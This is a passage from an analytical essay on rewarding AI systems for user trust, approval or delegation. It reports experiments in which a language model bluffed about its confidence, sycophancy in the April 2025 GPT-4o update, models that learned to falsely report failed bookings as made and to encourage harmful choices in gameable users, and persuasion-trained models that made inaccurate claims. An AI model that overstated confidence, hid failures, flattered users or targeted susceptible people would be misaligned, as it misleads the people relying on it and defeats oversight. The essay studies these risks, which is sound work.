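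The game also assumes that the engineer sees the true result of every task she delegates, not just the agent's account of it. If the AI can hide failures, concealment and overconfidence reinforce each other. In the example, a bluff has an 80% chance of failing and costing the AI the next fee. If the AI could hide half its failures without making her suspicious, that risk would drop to 40%, and bluffing would pay even for an AI that valued the current fee only half as much as the next one.

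### A language model in the game

Arghal and colleagues tested whether a language model would bluff in the agent's role. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and told it its true chance of success on each task, either 85% or 15%, so that it couldn't overstate its confidence by honest mistake. The user in the game was a mathematical rule with a threshold of 60%. The researchers varied the user's initial beliefs about the agent and the weight on the current fee, which gave 100 situations and about 4,000 reports.

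The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of those it would probably complete. It overstated its confidence on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 situations.

The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts, doing so 72% of the time in situations where a strategic agent should always bluff. The researchers had asked it to state the payoff it expected from each report. Where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, its stated payoffs implied only a 68% chance of delegation. Where its reputation would survive any failure, it expected less than half of the next fee. Its reports mostly fitted these estimates, so it seems to have bluffed less than predicted because it underestimated the user's trust. If that is right, a model that understood its users better would bluff more.

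The instructions explain part of the result, because they told the model that it was "STRATEGIC", that its report need not match its true chance of success, and that it should maximize its payoff. The headline figure comes from the prompt that produced the least bluffing, and other wordings produced bluffing on 62% to 86% of hard tasks. The experiment shows that a model can find a profitable lie when its instructions encourage lying. The model wasn't trained on delegation, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly training would produce the same behaviour in a model whose instructions didn't mention strategy.

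In a further test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of success on each one twice, once when asked plainly and once inside the game. The researchers collected 1,088 pairs of estimates.

| | Plain question | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
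| Share correct when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The overconfidence gap doubled, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from worse answers and the rest from higher stated confidence, so the model exaggerated less than the doubling suggests. The researchers don't know why accuracy fell. It still fell when they shortened the game prompt, allowed longer output or dropped the instruction to reason.

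The model's confidence became less informative in the game, which is better evidence of distortion. With plain questions, its average confidence was 0.285 higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and in the game the difference was 0.139. More than half of its reports in the game gave a confidence of exactly 1. A user who saw only the reports from the game would have found it much harder to tell which answers to rely on.

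### What bluffing costs the user

With the earlier payoffs (10 for a working feature, 4 for the engineer's effort and 1 for the AI's fee), the engineer gains 2 by delegating an easy task and loses 5 by delegating a hard one. If all the AIs were honest, she would gain 120 over 100 tasks. If half are strategic and always report high confidence, she also delegates 20 hard tasks and loses 100 on them, so she gains only 20 overall. Being suspicious doesn't help her, because she still does better by accepting the high reports than by refusing them.

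If 70% of the AIs are strategic, a user who believes every report loses 20 overall. A user who knows about the bluffing can't tell which high reports are true, so she delegates nothing and breaks even. She still misses the 120 she would have gained with honest AIs.

Arghal and colleagues did the same calculation using the language model's measured rate of bluffing. A user who took its reports at face value would lose 68% of the gains that honest reports would have brought. Of that loss, 71% would remain even for a user who knew exactly how the model reported and updated her beliefs perfectly. Warning people that an AI exaggerates is therefore of limited help.

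Greater ability reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. In these calculations, 80% of tasks are easy for an able AI and 20% for a less able one. If every AI is strategic, a trusting user does better without any AI unless at least 64% of AIs are able. Even if all AIs are able, she loses 36% of the potential gains.

These figures combine measured behaviour with assumptions. The experiment covered only the first round, and the researchers assumed that strategic AIs always bluff in the second. The user in the calculations also never delegates just to learn how good an AI is, as a patient person might. No human users took part, and people can do much worse than even the face-value user, who at least refuses to delegate when the AI reports low confidence.

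### Conforming to the supervisor's opinion

An AI can also raise its chances of being given a decision by telling the person what she already thinks. Economists have long studied this behaviour in employees. Suppose a firm pays a worker to investigate a question but can't observe how hard he works or check his answer against the truth. It can only ask his supervisor to assess the report. She will judge it partly by whether it agrees with her own information, so a worker who has some idea of her view gains by moving his report towards it.

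Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that a firm creates the desire to conform when it tries to make people work. Pay based on subjective evaluation gives workers a reason to investigate but also a reason to agree with the boss. A firm may therefore do better without incentive pay, getting honest reports from people who work less hard.

The woman choosing a pension fund is in the supervisor's position when she compares two AIs' pitches. If she already favours cheap index funds, an AI that proposes one will look competent to her, whether it has studied her circumstances or guessed her opinion. This distortion can be harder to spot than overconfidence because the AI needn't claim to be certain. Prendergast also finds that conformity is likely to lead firms to centralize decisions, which makes sense if workers who repeat the boss's opinion add little to it. For the same reason,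 the woman would gain less by delegating to an AI that had learned to anticipate her views.

Ewerhart and Schmitz reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that the trade-off between effort and honesty isn't inevitable. They show that under an optimally designed contract, the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. The problem would then be the simple contracts that produce yes men, and a reward that depends only on whether the person delegates is a very simple contract.

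### Robots that plan around trust

Robotics researchers have made human trust part of a machine's objective, so they can compare the behaviour that maximizes trust with the behaviour that completes the task. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm and a person cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or move the object themselves. The team earned the most if the robot moved the glass successfully and lost the most if the robot broke it.

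The researchers used the choices and trust ratings of 222 online participants to model how trust changes and how it affects people's willingness to let the robot continue. They used this model to plan the robot's actions for the best team score. The resulting robot moved the bottles first, to gain people's trust, and the glass last. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 in the laboratory, people stepped in less often with this robot than with one whose planning didn't account for trust, and the team scored higher. The robot in these experiments never failed, so any increase in trust was an improvement.

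The researchers then simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times in ten and could also fail on purpose. When they programmed it to maximize trust, it reached for the glass first. People trust the robot least at the start, so they are most likely to step in then, which keeps them from seeing it fail. If they don't step in, an early failure does less damage because there is less trust to lose.

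The robot that maximized the team's score instead began with the can to gauge the person's trust. If the person let it continue, it deliberately dropped the harmless bottles so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. It averaged −1.36 over 10,000 simulated runs, while the robot that maximized trust averaged −1.65.

The difference is modest, and reaching for the glass first isn't always a sign of a bad objective. When the researchers didn't allow deliberate failures, the robot that maximized the score also reached for the glass first. But to get the best result for the team, the robot sometimes had to lower people's trust in it, and a robot rewarded for trust had no reason to do that. Chen and colleagues' robot had to lower trust by dropping things because it couldn't speak, whereas a chatbot could warn the person that it would probably fail.

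Leaving trust out of the reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulated a robot that scans buildings for threats and advises a human partner whether to put on heavy protective gear. The reward covered only time and injuries. The robot advised honestly if it assumed that a distrustful partner would ignore its advice, but if it assumed that the partner would do the opposite, it gave wrong advice to get the right action. In that case, it also drove trust down when trust was middling, because a strongly distrustful partner was as predictable as a strongly trusting one, and failures changed trust faster than successes did.

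Guo and colleagues largely corrected this by adding a "trust-seeking reward". Despite its name, the robot received this reward when its advice proved right, not when the partner followed it. The correction failed at the last building, where there was no later trust to gain, and it lowered the team's score in some cases where trust started low. All of these results come from simulations without human partners. Still, the robot became more honest because it was rewarded for correct advice, and a reward for delegation includes no such incentive.

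### When reputation keeps an adviser honest

An AI that overstates its confidence should lose users when it fails, and experiments on human advisers support this when people see the results. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either accurate or inaccurate. Participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. Confidence helped the accurate advisers, but participants gave the confident, inaccurate advisers low ratings for credibility.

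In a second experiment, people either could not get the feedback or had to pay for it. Confident advisers then had more influence whether or not they were accurate, and the more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in buying information about his record. Overstating confidence can therefore make people less inclined to check whether that confidence is justified.

Competition can make overconfidence worse. In the experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, people who sold advice were overconfident, which helped them sell, and they became more overconfident when they had to compete with other sellers. A rater who picks the better of two AI pitches creates similar competition.

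Even when results become known, an adviser who wants to seem accurate has reasons to distort his advice. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, show that an expert whose reputation depends on both his report and the eventual outcome typically doesn't want to report exactly what he knows. *Reputation in Markets*, lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), gives a simpler example. Suppose an index fund is best for 80% of clients, a smart financial adviser always knows which fund is best, and a poor one is right 60% of the time. If both report honestly, the smart adviser recommends the index fund to 80% of clients and the poor one to 56%. A client who thinks her adviser is equally likely to be smart or poor should raise her estimate that he is smart to 59% if he recommends the index fund, and lower it to 31% if he recommends anything else. An adviser who wants to look smart will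 therefore recommend the index fund even to some clients who need something different.

Concern for reputation can even lead a well-meaning adviser to make bad decisions. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, imagine a mechanic whose customers can see which repairs he has done, but not whether the cars needed them. A crooked mechanic always replaces the engine. An honest one who has replaced several in a row may do only a tune-up on a car that needs a new engine, to prove that he isn't a crook. Customers foresee this and stay away once he has replaced that many. He then avoids the replacement that would drive them away, so they leave one replacement sooner, and the reasoning repeats until he gets almost no work. An AI that manages pensions might similarly avoid the best fund for a client because its developer has a stake in the provider and the choice could look self-serving.

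This outcome depends on customers who think only about the current repair. Ely and Välimäki show that it needn't occur when everyone considers the long term. *When is Reputation Bad?* adds that the danger arises when customers are free to stay away and any action that would attract them might also be a sign of a bad adviser.

In other models, reputation encourages effort. Wolitzky describes one in which customers learn about a firm through breakdowns that prove its quality is low. Firms with the best reputations then try hardest because they have the most to lose. In the Confidence Game, the most trusted AIs instead bluff the most, because an AI's failed task can be bad luck rather than proof of low quality. Reputation also encourages more effort while customers remain unsure about a firm. Once the firm has a long record of success, one more result hardly changes their opinion, so it can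 safely stop trying. Frequent new versions of an AI could keep users unsure enough to pay attention to each result, but if each version differed too much from the last, users could learn nothing about it from its predecessors' record.

Ordinary RLHF gives an AI little reason to protect its reputation. The reward model scores one response at a time, so a failure next week doesn't lower the reward for today's response. In the Confidence Game, this is equivalent to the AI giving no weight to the second round. As long as the engineer still delegates after high reports, the AI's only best strategy is to bluff on every hard task. Raters who have had bad experiences might mark down confident claims in general, but that would penalize honest confidence as well. A developer could instead score the stated confidence against results with a proper scoring rule, which ordinarily makes honesty the best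 policy. However, Arghal and colleagues cite several works, including *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), on how such guarantees can fail when the forecaster has a stake in the decision.

The developer does have a lasting reputation, and it can see far more results than any one user. In the example, an honest AI fails at 10% of the tasks it reports high confidence in, and one that always bluffs fails at 38%. The engineer can learn little from one failure, but 100 results would usually be enough to distinguish the two AIs. Where results arrive quickly, as in software, a company can collect that many in minutes, but it also has to record real failures and be willing to give up some delegation to correct them.

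## What happened when language models were trained on human approval

Approval is the closest thing to willingness to delegate that developers already train on at a large scale. It is a favourable reaction to an AI's output, such as a thumbs-up, a high rating or a preference for one answer over another. People who approve of an answer have at least had the chance to read it, so any fault they miss will probably also go unnoticed by people who delegate. The comparison is imperfect because people may like an answer without wanting the AI to act on it.

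The best-documented fault is sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found it in all five leading AI assistants it tested, across four kinds of writing task. In the human comparisons that developers use for training, raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Selecting the answers that a reward model scored highest sometimes produced less truthful answers.

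This suggested that human preferences helped cause sycophancy, but it could also come from the text models learn from before anyone rates their answers. Shapira and colleagues later worked out when training amplifies sycophancy, and Wen and colleagues showed that approval can rise with little improvement in correctness. By then, there had been a larger example in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

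### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

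OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was brief and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

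A small example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. If thumbs-ups make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer wins by 0.64 to 0.56. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.62 to 0.58. The order reverses at one third, and a developer who doesn't know where that point lies could cross it with an ordinary adjustment. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights.)

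The update passed most of OpenAI's tests. It did well on the standard evaluations of behaviour, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, compared their reactions with those of other users, and found that they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the model.

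The trial with users was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups by flattery would do well both in training and in the trial. A developer who trained an AI on willingness to delegate and then tested it by counting how often people delegated would have the same problem. The expert testers were more useful because they judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, rather than whether it earned a thumbs-up.

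OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials looked good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and try new models with volunteers first. It also planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help with flattery that people tire of, but less with bad advice they never recognize as bad.

The episode is good evidence that approval data can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but it doesn't show how large the contribution was, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also said that thumbs-down ratings are often useful because they usually mean something went wrong.

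### Manipulating only the susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model using only the reactions of simulated users, played by other language models. In each round, the model held conversations, and the researchers trained it to produce more like those that got especially good reactions and fewer like those that got especially bad ones. The model had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start, but within a few rounds it was behaving harmfully in all four of the settings they tried.

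In one of these settings, which comes close to delegation, a user asks the AI to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to react badly when the AI admitted the error, so the model learned to report that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Lang and colleagues had predicted this kind of behaviour with their example of an agent that hides failed installations.

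In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. Williams and colleagues made some of these users "gameable", meaning they rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while still advising everyone else properly.

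Ratings from 98% of users didn't stop the model from encouraging the other 2%, because it could tell the two groups apart. Suppose encouragement gains one point with a gameable user and loses one with anybody else. If two of 100 users are gameable, encouraging everyone loses 96 points overall, so a model that couldn't distinguish them would learn to stop, but one that could would gain two points by encouraging only those two.

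This makes the behaviour difficult to detect. Training on user feedback often didn't change the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the scores didn't change at all. The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even as three quarters of the training material, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the test scores. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

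No real users took part, and the researchers designed feedback that would reward bad behaviour. They call one setting unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people give such feedback, but it does show that even a small number could be enough to teach a model bad behaviour. The models were small by today's standards, although a larger one, with 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

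Targeting would probably be a greater problem with delegation than with paid ratings. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about its rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on people in general. But a user reveals a good deal about herself as she talks. If the woman with the pension mentions that money matters frighten her and that she trusts the AI completely, she has given it evidence that reassurance will probably be enough. In the puzzle experiments, people who reported more trust in AI were also more likely to follow its wrong answers.

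### Whether agreement earns trust

Real people do seem to reward sycophancy, at least when they ask for advice about their personal lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common sycophancy was. Across 11 language models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

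For most of the other material, the researchers counted only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action. On general requests for advice, a typical model took such a position on fewer than a third of the questions. The comparison therefore shows only that models lean towards approval when they take a side.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that the forum had decided against them, and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight exchanges about a real conflict in their lives. People who received support were more convinced they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

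Participants nevertheless thought better of the supportive AI, rating its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats and one of the experiments with imagined disputes, they reported 6% to 8% more trust in the AI's ability and 6% to 9% more trust in its morals, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In the live chats, these gains were about half a point on scales that ran up to seven. The change in each person's opinion was small but consistent, and a reward fitted to such ratings would favour support over criticism.

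Trust in an AI's ability matters most for delegation. People in these experiments rated an AI as more capable and more dependable when it took their side in a quarrel, though taking their side has little to do with either quality. If people delegate to AIs they think are capable, flattery about one matter could make them more willing to hand the AI another. This remains a prediction, because nobody in the experiments delegated anything.

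In the live chats, this preference may not have been a mistake. According to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The critical chatbot therefore condemned people whatever they had done, even though the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have rated the critical chatbot lower because it was wrong about them. The imagined disputes are better evidence of a mistake, because people preferred the supportive reply even though the forum had judged the person to be at fault.

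No group talked to a balanced adviser either. Cheng and colleagues compared only the two extremes because they found that people often took neutral replies as support. That choice may explain why their results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose participants most often wanted to consult an adviser that disagreed with their decision but shared their reasons. People may mind being told that they behaved badly, but not that they should do something else.

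One experiment also varied whether the reply supposedly came from an AI or a person. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their views of the dispute just as much. Asking people how much they trusted an AI would therefore be a poor way for a developer to measure how much it had affected them.

### Training a model to persuade

An AI can be rewarded for how people rate it or for how much it changes their beliefs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used belief change as the reward, with real people. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The model was instructed to argue for a position on the issue, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

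The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models directly on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
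|---|---|---|
| Llama models, replies picked by the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Llama models, fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version compared with August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
| Largest Llama model, told to make up information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 points |

Selecting replies for persuasiveness made the models more persuasive but somewhat less accurate. It raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their replies varied less and the reward model had less to choose from.

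The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Models persuaded people by making many checkable claims in a conversation, and models that made more of these claims got more of them wrong. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the AI made an estimated 22 such claims per conversation and about 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Nothing in the reward model's training would have led it to favor or penalize false claims.

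Most of the claims were true, so some of the persuasion may have improved people's understanding. The political arguments did not ask people to delegate a decision, but a pitch for delegation also works by changing someone's mind, and it could become more persuasive in the same way. An AI trained to get the woman to delegate her pension account could give her 22 facts about funds instead of five. She would probably find the pitch more convincing, and she couldn't check most of the facts during the conversation.

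People may not argue well enough to counter this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

### How users rated conversations they might regret

Experiments can show which behaviour approval would reward, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They used Claude to classify the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read private messages.

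The researchers were looking for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation could give someone false beliefs, lead her to judge by values that aren't hers, or lead her to act against her values. Since it's seldom clear from a transcript what a person truly values, they mostly measured the potential for each. For actions, a conversation had this potential if the user left value-laden decisions or messages largely to the AI, which is close to delegation. Some people asked what to say to a partner at every step and apparently sent Claude's wording unchanged.

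Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, occurring in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Usually, people asked Claude what to do and it told them, without pushing them to give up control.

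Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was much lower than average when there were signs that the user had then acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. It was still above average when users had come to believe something false and, in some cases, acted on it.

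The low ratings are less informative than they look. The researchers often recognized these cases because the user had expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted, and someone who says that would be expected to press thumbs-down. The people who rate conversations are also an unusual group, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, if people had disliked handing over these decisions when they did so, the ratings should have shown it.

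This is probably the most relevant evidence from real use for a developer who wants to reward delegation. People tended to approve of conversations in which they handed over personal decisions, and some regretted it once they saw the result. A user might at least give a rating after the regret sets in, whereas a reward for delegation would count the decision to hand over regardless of the result.

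### Signs of improvement

Anthropic reported in January 2026 that sycophantic behaviour had declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it hadn't disappeared. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but the decline has a plausible explanation. Companies now also train models on written principles and on examples generated from them, so approval is no longer the only influence on a model's behaviour.

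Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a person's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Picking the answers that the reward model scored highest barely changed how often answers were disempowering. This is better than the thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but the reward model still did little to discourage such answers.

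It is harder to say how sycophantic the newest models are. Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025, and companies have released several generations since. During the same period, the share of Claude's rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may, for example, have become more willing to discuss personal matters, or different people may have started to leave ratings. A model could become less sycophantic while people bring it more of the decisions where sycophancy does harm.

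### Whether human judgement is to blame

One response is that people judge well enough, but developers ask for their judgments badly. A thumbs-up button collects a quick reaction from someone who doesn't yet know how things will turn out, and developers then train the model as if that reaction were a considered opinion. There is decent evidence for this view. Expert testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o, and users' reactions helped OpenAI see the problem within two days. Some users said they regretted sending messages Claude had written. Anthropic's reward model, which the company trained with honesty in mind, didn't favour disempowering answers the way users' ratings did.

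If this is right, developers can do a lot by changing whom they ask, what they ask and when. But better questions won't help if people never find out they were wrong. People who adopted false beliefs after talking to Claude still rated it well. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic AI as objective or honest, and those who saw it as more objective were more affected by its support. The preference for sycophantic answers found in 2023 also appeared when people compared two answers side by side, a more careful method than a feedback button.

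Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may simply want to defer. Someone tired of a decision might prefer an AI that makes it for her, even after thinking it over, and she wouldn't necessarily be wrong. Her approval would then be sincere, and rewording the question wouldn't remove it, but it still wouldn't be evidence that the AI decides well.

Each explanation probably holds for different decisions. When people soon see the results, as with a flight that nobody booked, they judge well enough once they have the facts, and the main problem is asking them too early. If the results take decades or never become clear, asking later mostly yields the same impression. In either case, willingness to delegate is harder to repair as a signal than approval, because a person has to give it before the AI has decided anything.

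## What engagement-optimized recommender systems show

Anyone who scrolls through a social media feed is delegating on a small scale. A recommender system chooses which posts or videos to show, and the person sees each choice only once it is on the screen. The platform doesn't ask whether she is happy with this arrangement, but treats her continued scrolling as a yes. Companies have trained recommender systems on such signals for well over a decade, much longer than they have trained chatbots on approval, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about where the signals mislead.

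### From one video to the next

Facebook's video feed is a typical recommender system. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a lightweight model first narrows the available videos to about 1,000. Other models predict which of these the user will find most relevant and valuable, and the system then scores the top 200 and shows the highest-scoring ones first. Whatever the user does next, such as watching to the end or swiping away, becomes training data for the models that choose their later videos.

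A general goal such as keeping people entertained doesn't settle which post to show next, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) points out. Platforms therefore mostly predict engagement, meaning actions that people take on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. They describe the core of a typical ranking score as a weighted sum of predictions,

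$$\text{score}=w_1P(\text{click})+w_2P(\text{like})+w_3P(\text{reply})+\dots,$$

often with hundreds of adjustments. Engagement optimization means ranking items to maximize a score like this.

Ranking feeds for engagement gets people to use a platform more. In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a roughly chronological feed. Over the next three months, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Economists would call this a revealed preference for the engagement-ranked feed, because people's behaviour implies that they want it, as distinct from a stated preference, which is what people say they want.

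### More use, less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness can go wrong by relying on revealed preference. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

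In their model, a person has impulsive preferences and considered ones. After each item, there is a probability $p$ that impulse carries her straight on to the next. Otherwise her considered preferences decide whether she stays. By those preferences, each item is worth $v$ on average for as long as she is interested, and her interest survives each item with probability $q$. Each item also takes up time that she could have spent on something worth $W$. On average she wants $1/(1-q)$ items, but impulse makes her view another $p/(1-p)$ after she has had enough. Her expected use and the value she gets from it are therefore

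$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

She opens the app only if she expects $S$ not to be negative.

Suppose $v=1.5$, $W=1$ and $q=0.9$. The user wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in total. She loses 1 on each further item.

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Gripping | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
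| As gripping as she will tolerate | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Mild, but interesting for longer | 0.923 | 0.5 | 14 | 5.5 |

If a platform replaced the mild feed with the gripping one, her use would rise from 11 items to 14, while the value she got from it would fall from 4 to 1. Her use peaks at 15 items, where she gains nothing. If the feed became any more gripping, she would stop opening the app, so the platform would see her use grow steadily and then suddenly stop. But her use would also rise to 14 if the platform found content that interested her for longer, and then she would be better off. The platform can't tell from the length of her visits which of these has happened.

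Return visits are somewhat more informative, because a user decides whether to open the app based on her considered preferences. Still, she would return to both the mild feed and the gripping one, since she prefers either to staying away.

People can also use a platform more without getting more value from it, even when they aren't acting on impulse, if its content takes longer to give them what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An AI rewarded for continued use might similarly spread a pension decision over ten conversations. But Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement is nearly as good as maximizing value when no content is very gripping and all of it is about equally valuable.

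The model assumes that people's considered preferences are their real ones, but someone who enjoys spending an evening on videos might disagree. It also can't show how gripping real feeds are. The European Commission thinks some are too gripping. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's preliminary finding in February that TikTok's infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode", which is close to what $p$ represents. *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (Euronews, 2026) covers a similar finding in July.

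In November, the Commission objected to how TikTok chooses videos, in a notice headed *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. According to the Commission's press release, the algorithm treats repeated viewing of weight-loss videos as a positive sign of interest and recommends more of them. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission thinks TikTok failed to assess and reduce the risks of such repetition. TikTok disputes the February and November findings. They are preliminary and concern legal duties, so they don't measure how many people watch more than they want to.

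### What Twitter users said they wanted

One way to test revealed preference is to ask people about the posts that an engagement ranking picks for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The audit compares what the two rankings select, but it can't show their long-term effects because participants didn't use either feed over time.

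Participants wanted to see the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted to see the political tweets chosen by the engagement ranking less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. The engagement ranking also favoured tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 among political tweets) and hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking, so the ranking looked better when judged by time spent than by what people said they wanted.

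Economists often trust behaviour more than survey answers, since people may say what they think they ought to want. Milli and colleagues' results can't rule out that people answered this way. But even engagement may not depend on hostile posts. In an experiment cited by Milli and colleagues, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved such posts further down people's Twitter feeds and found that people liked and shared posts no less.

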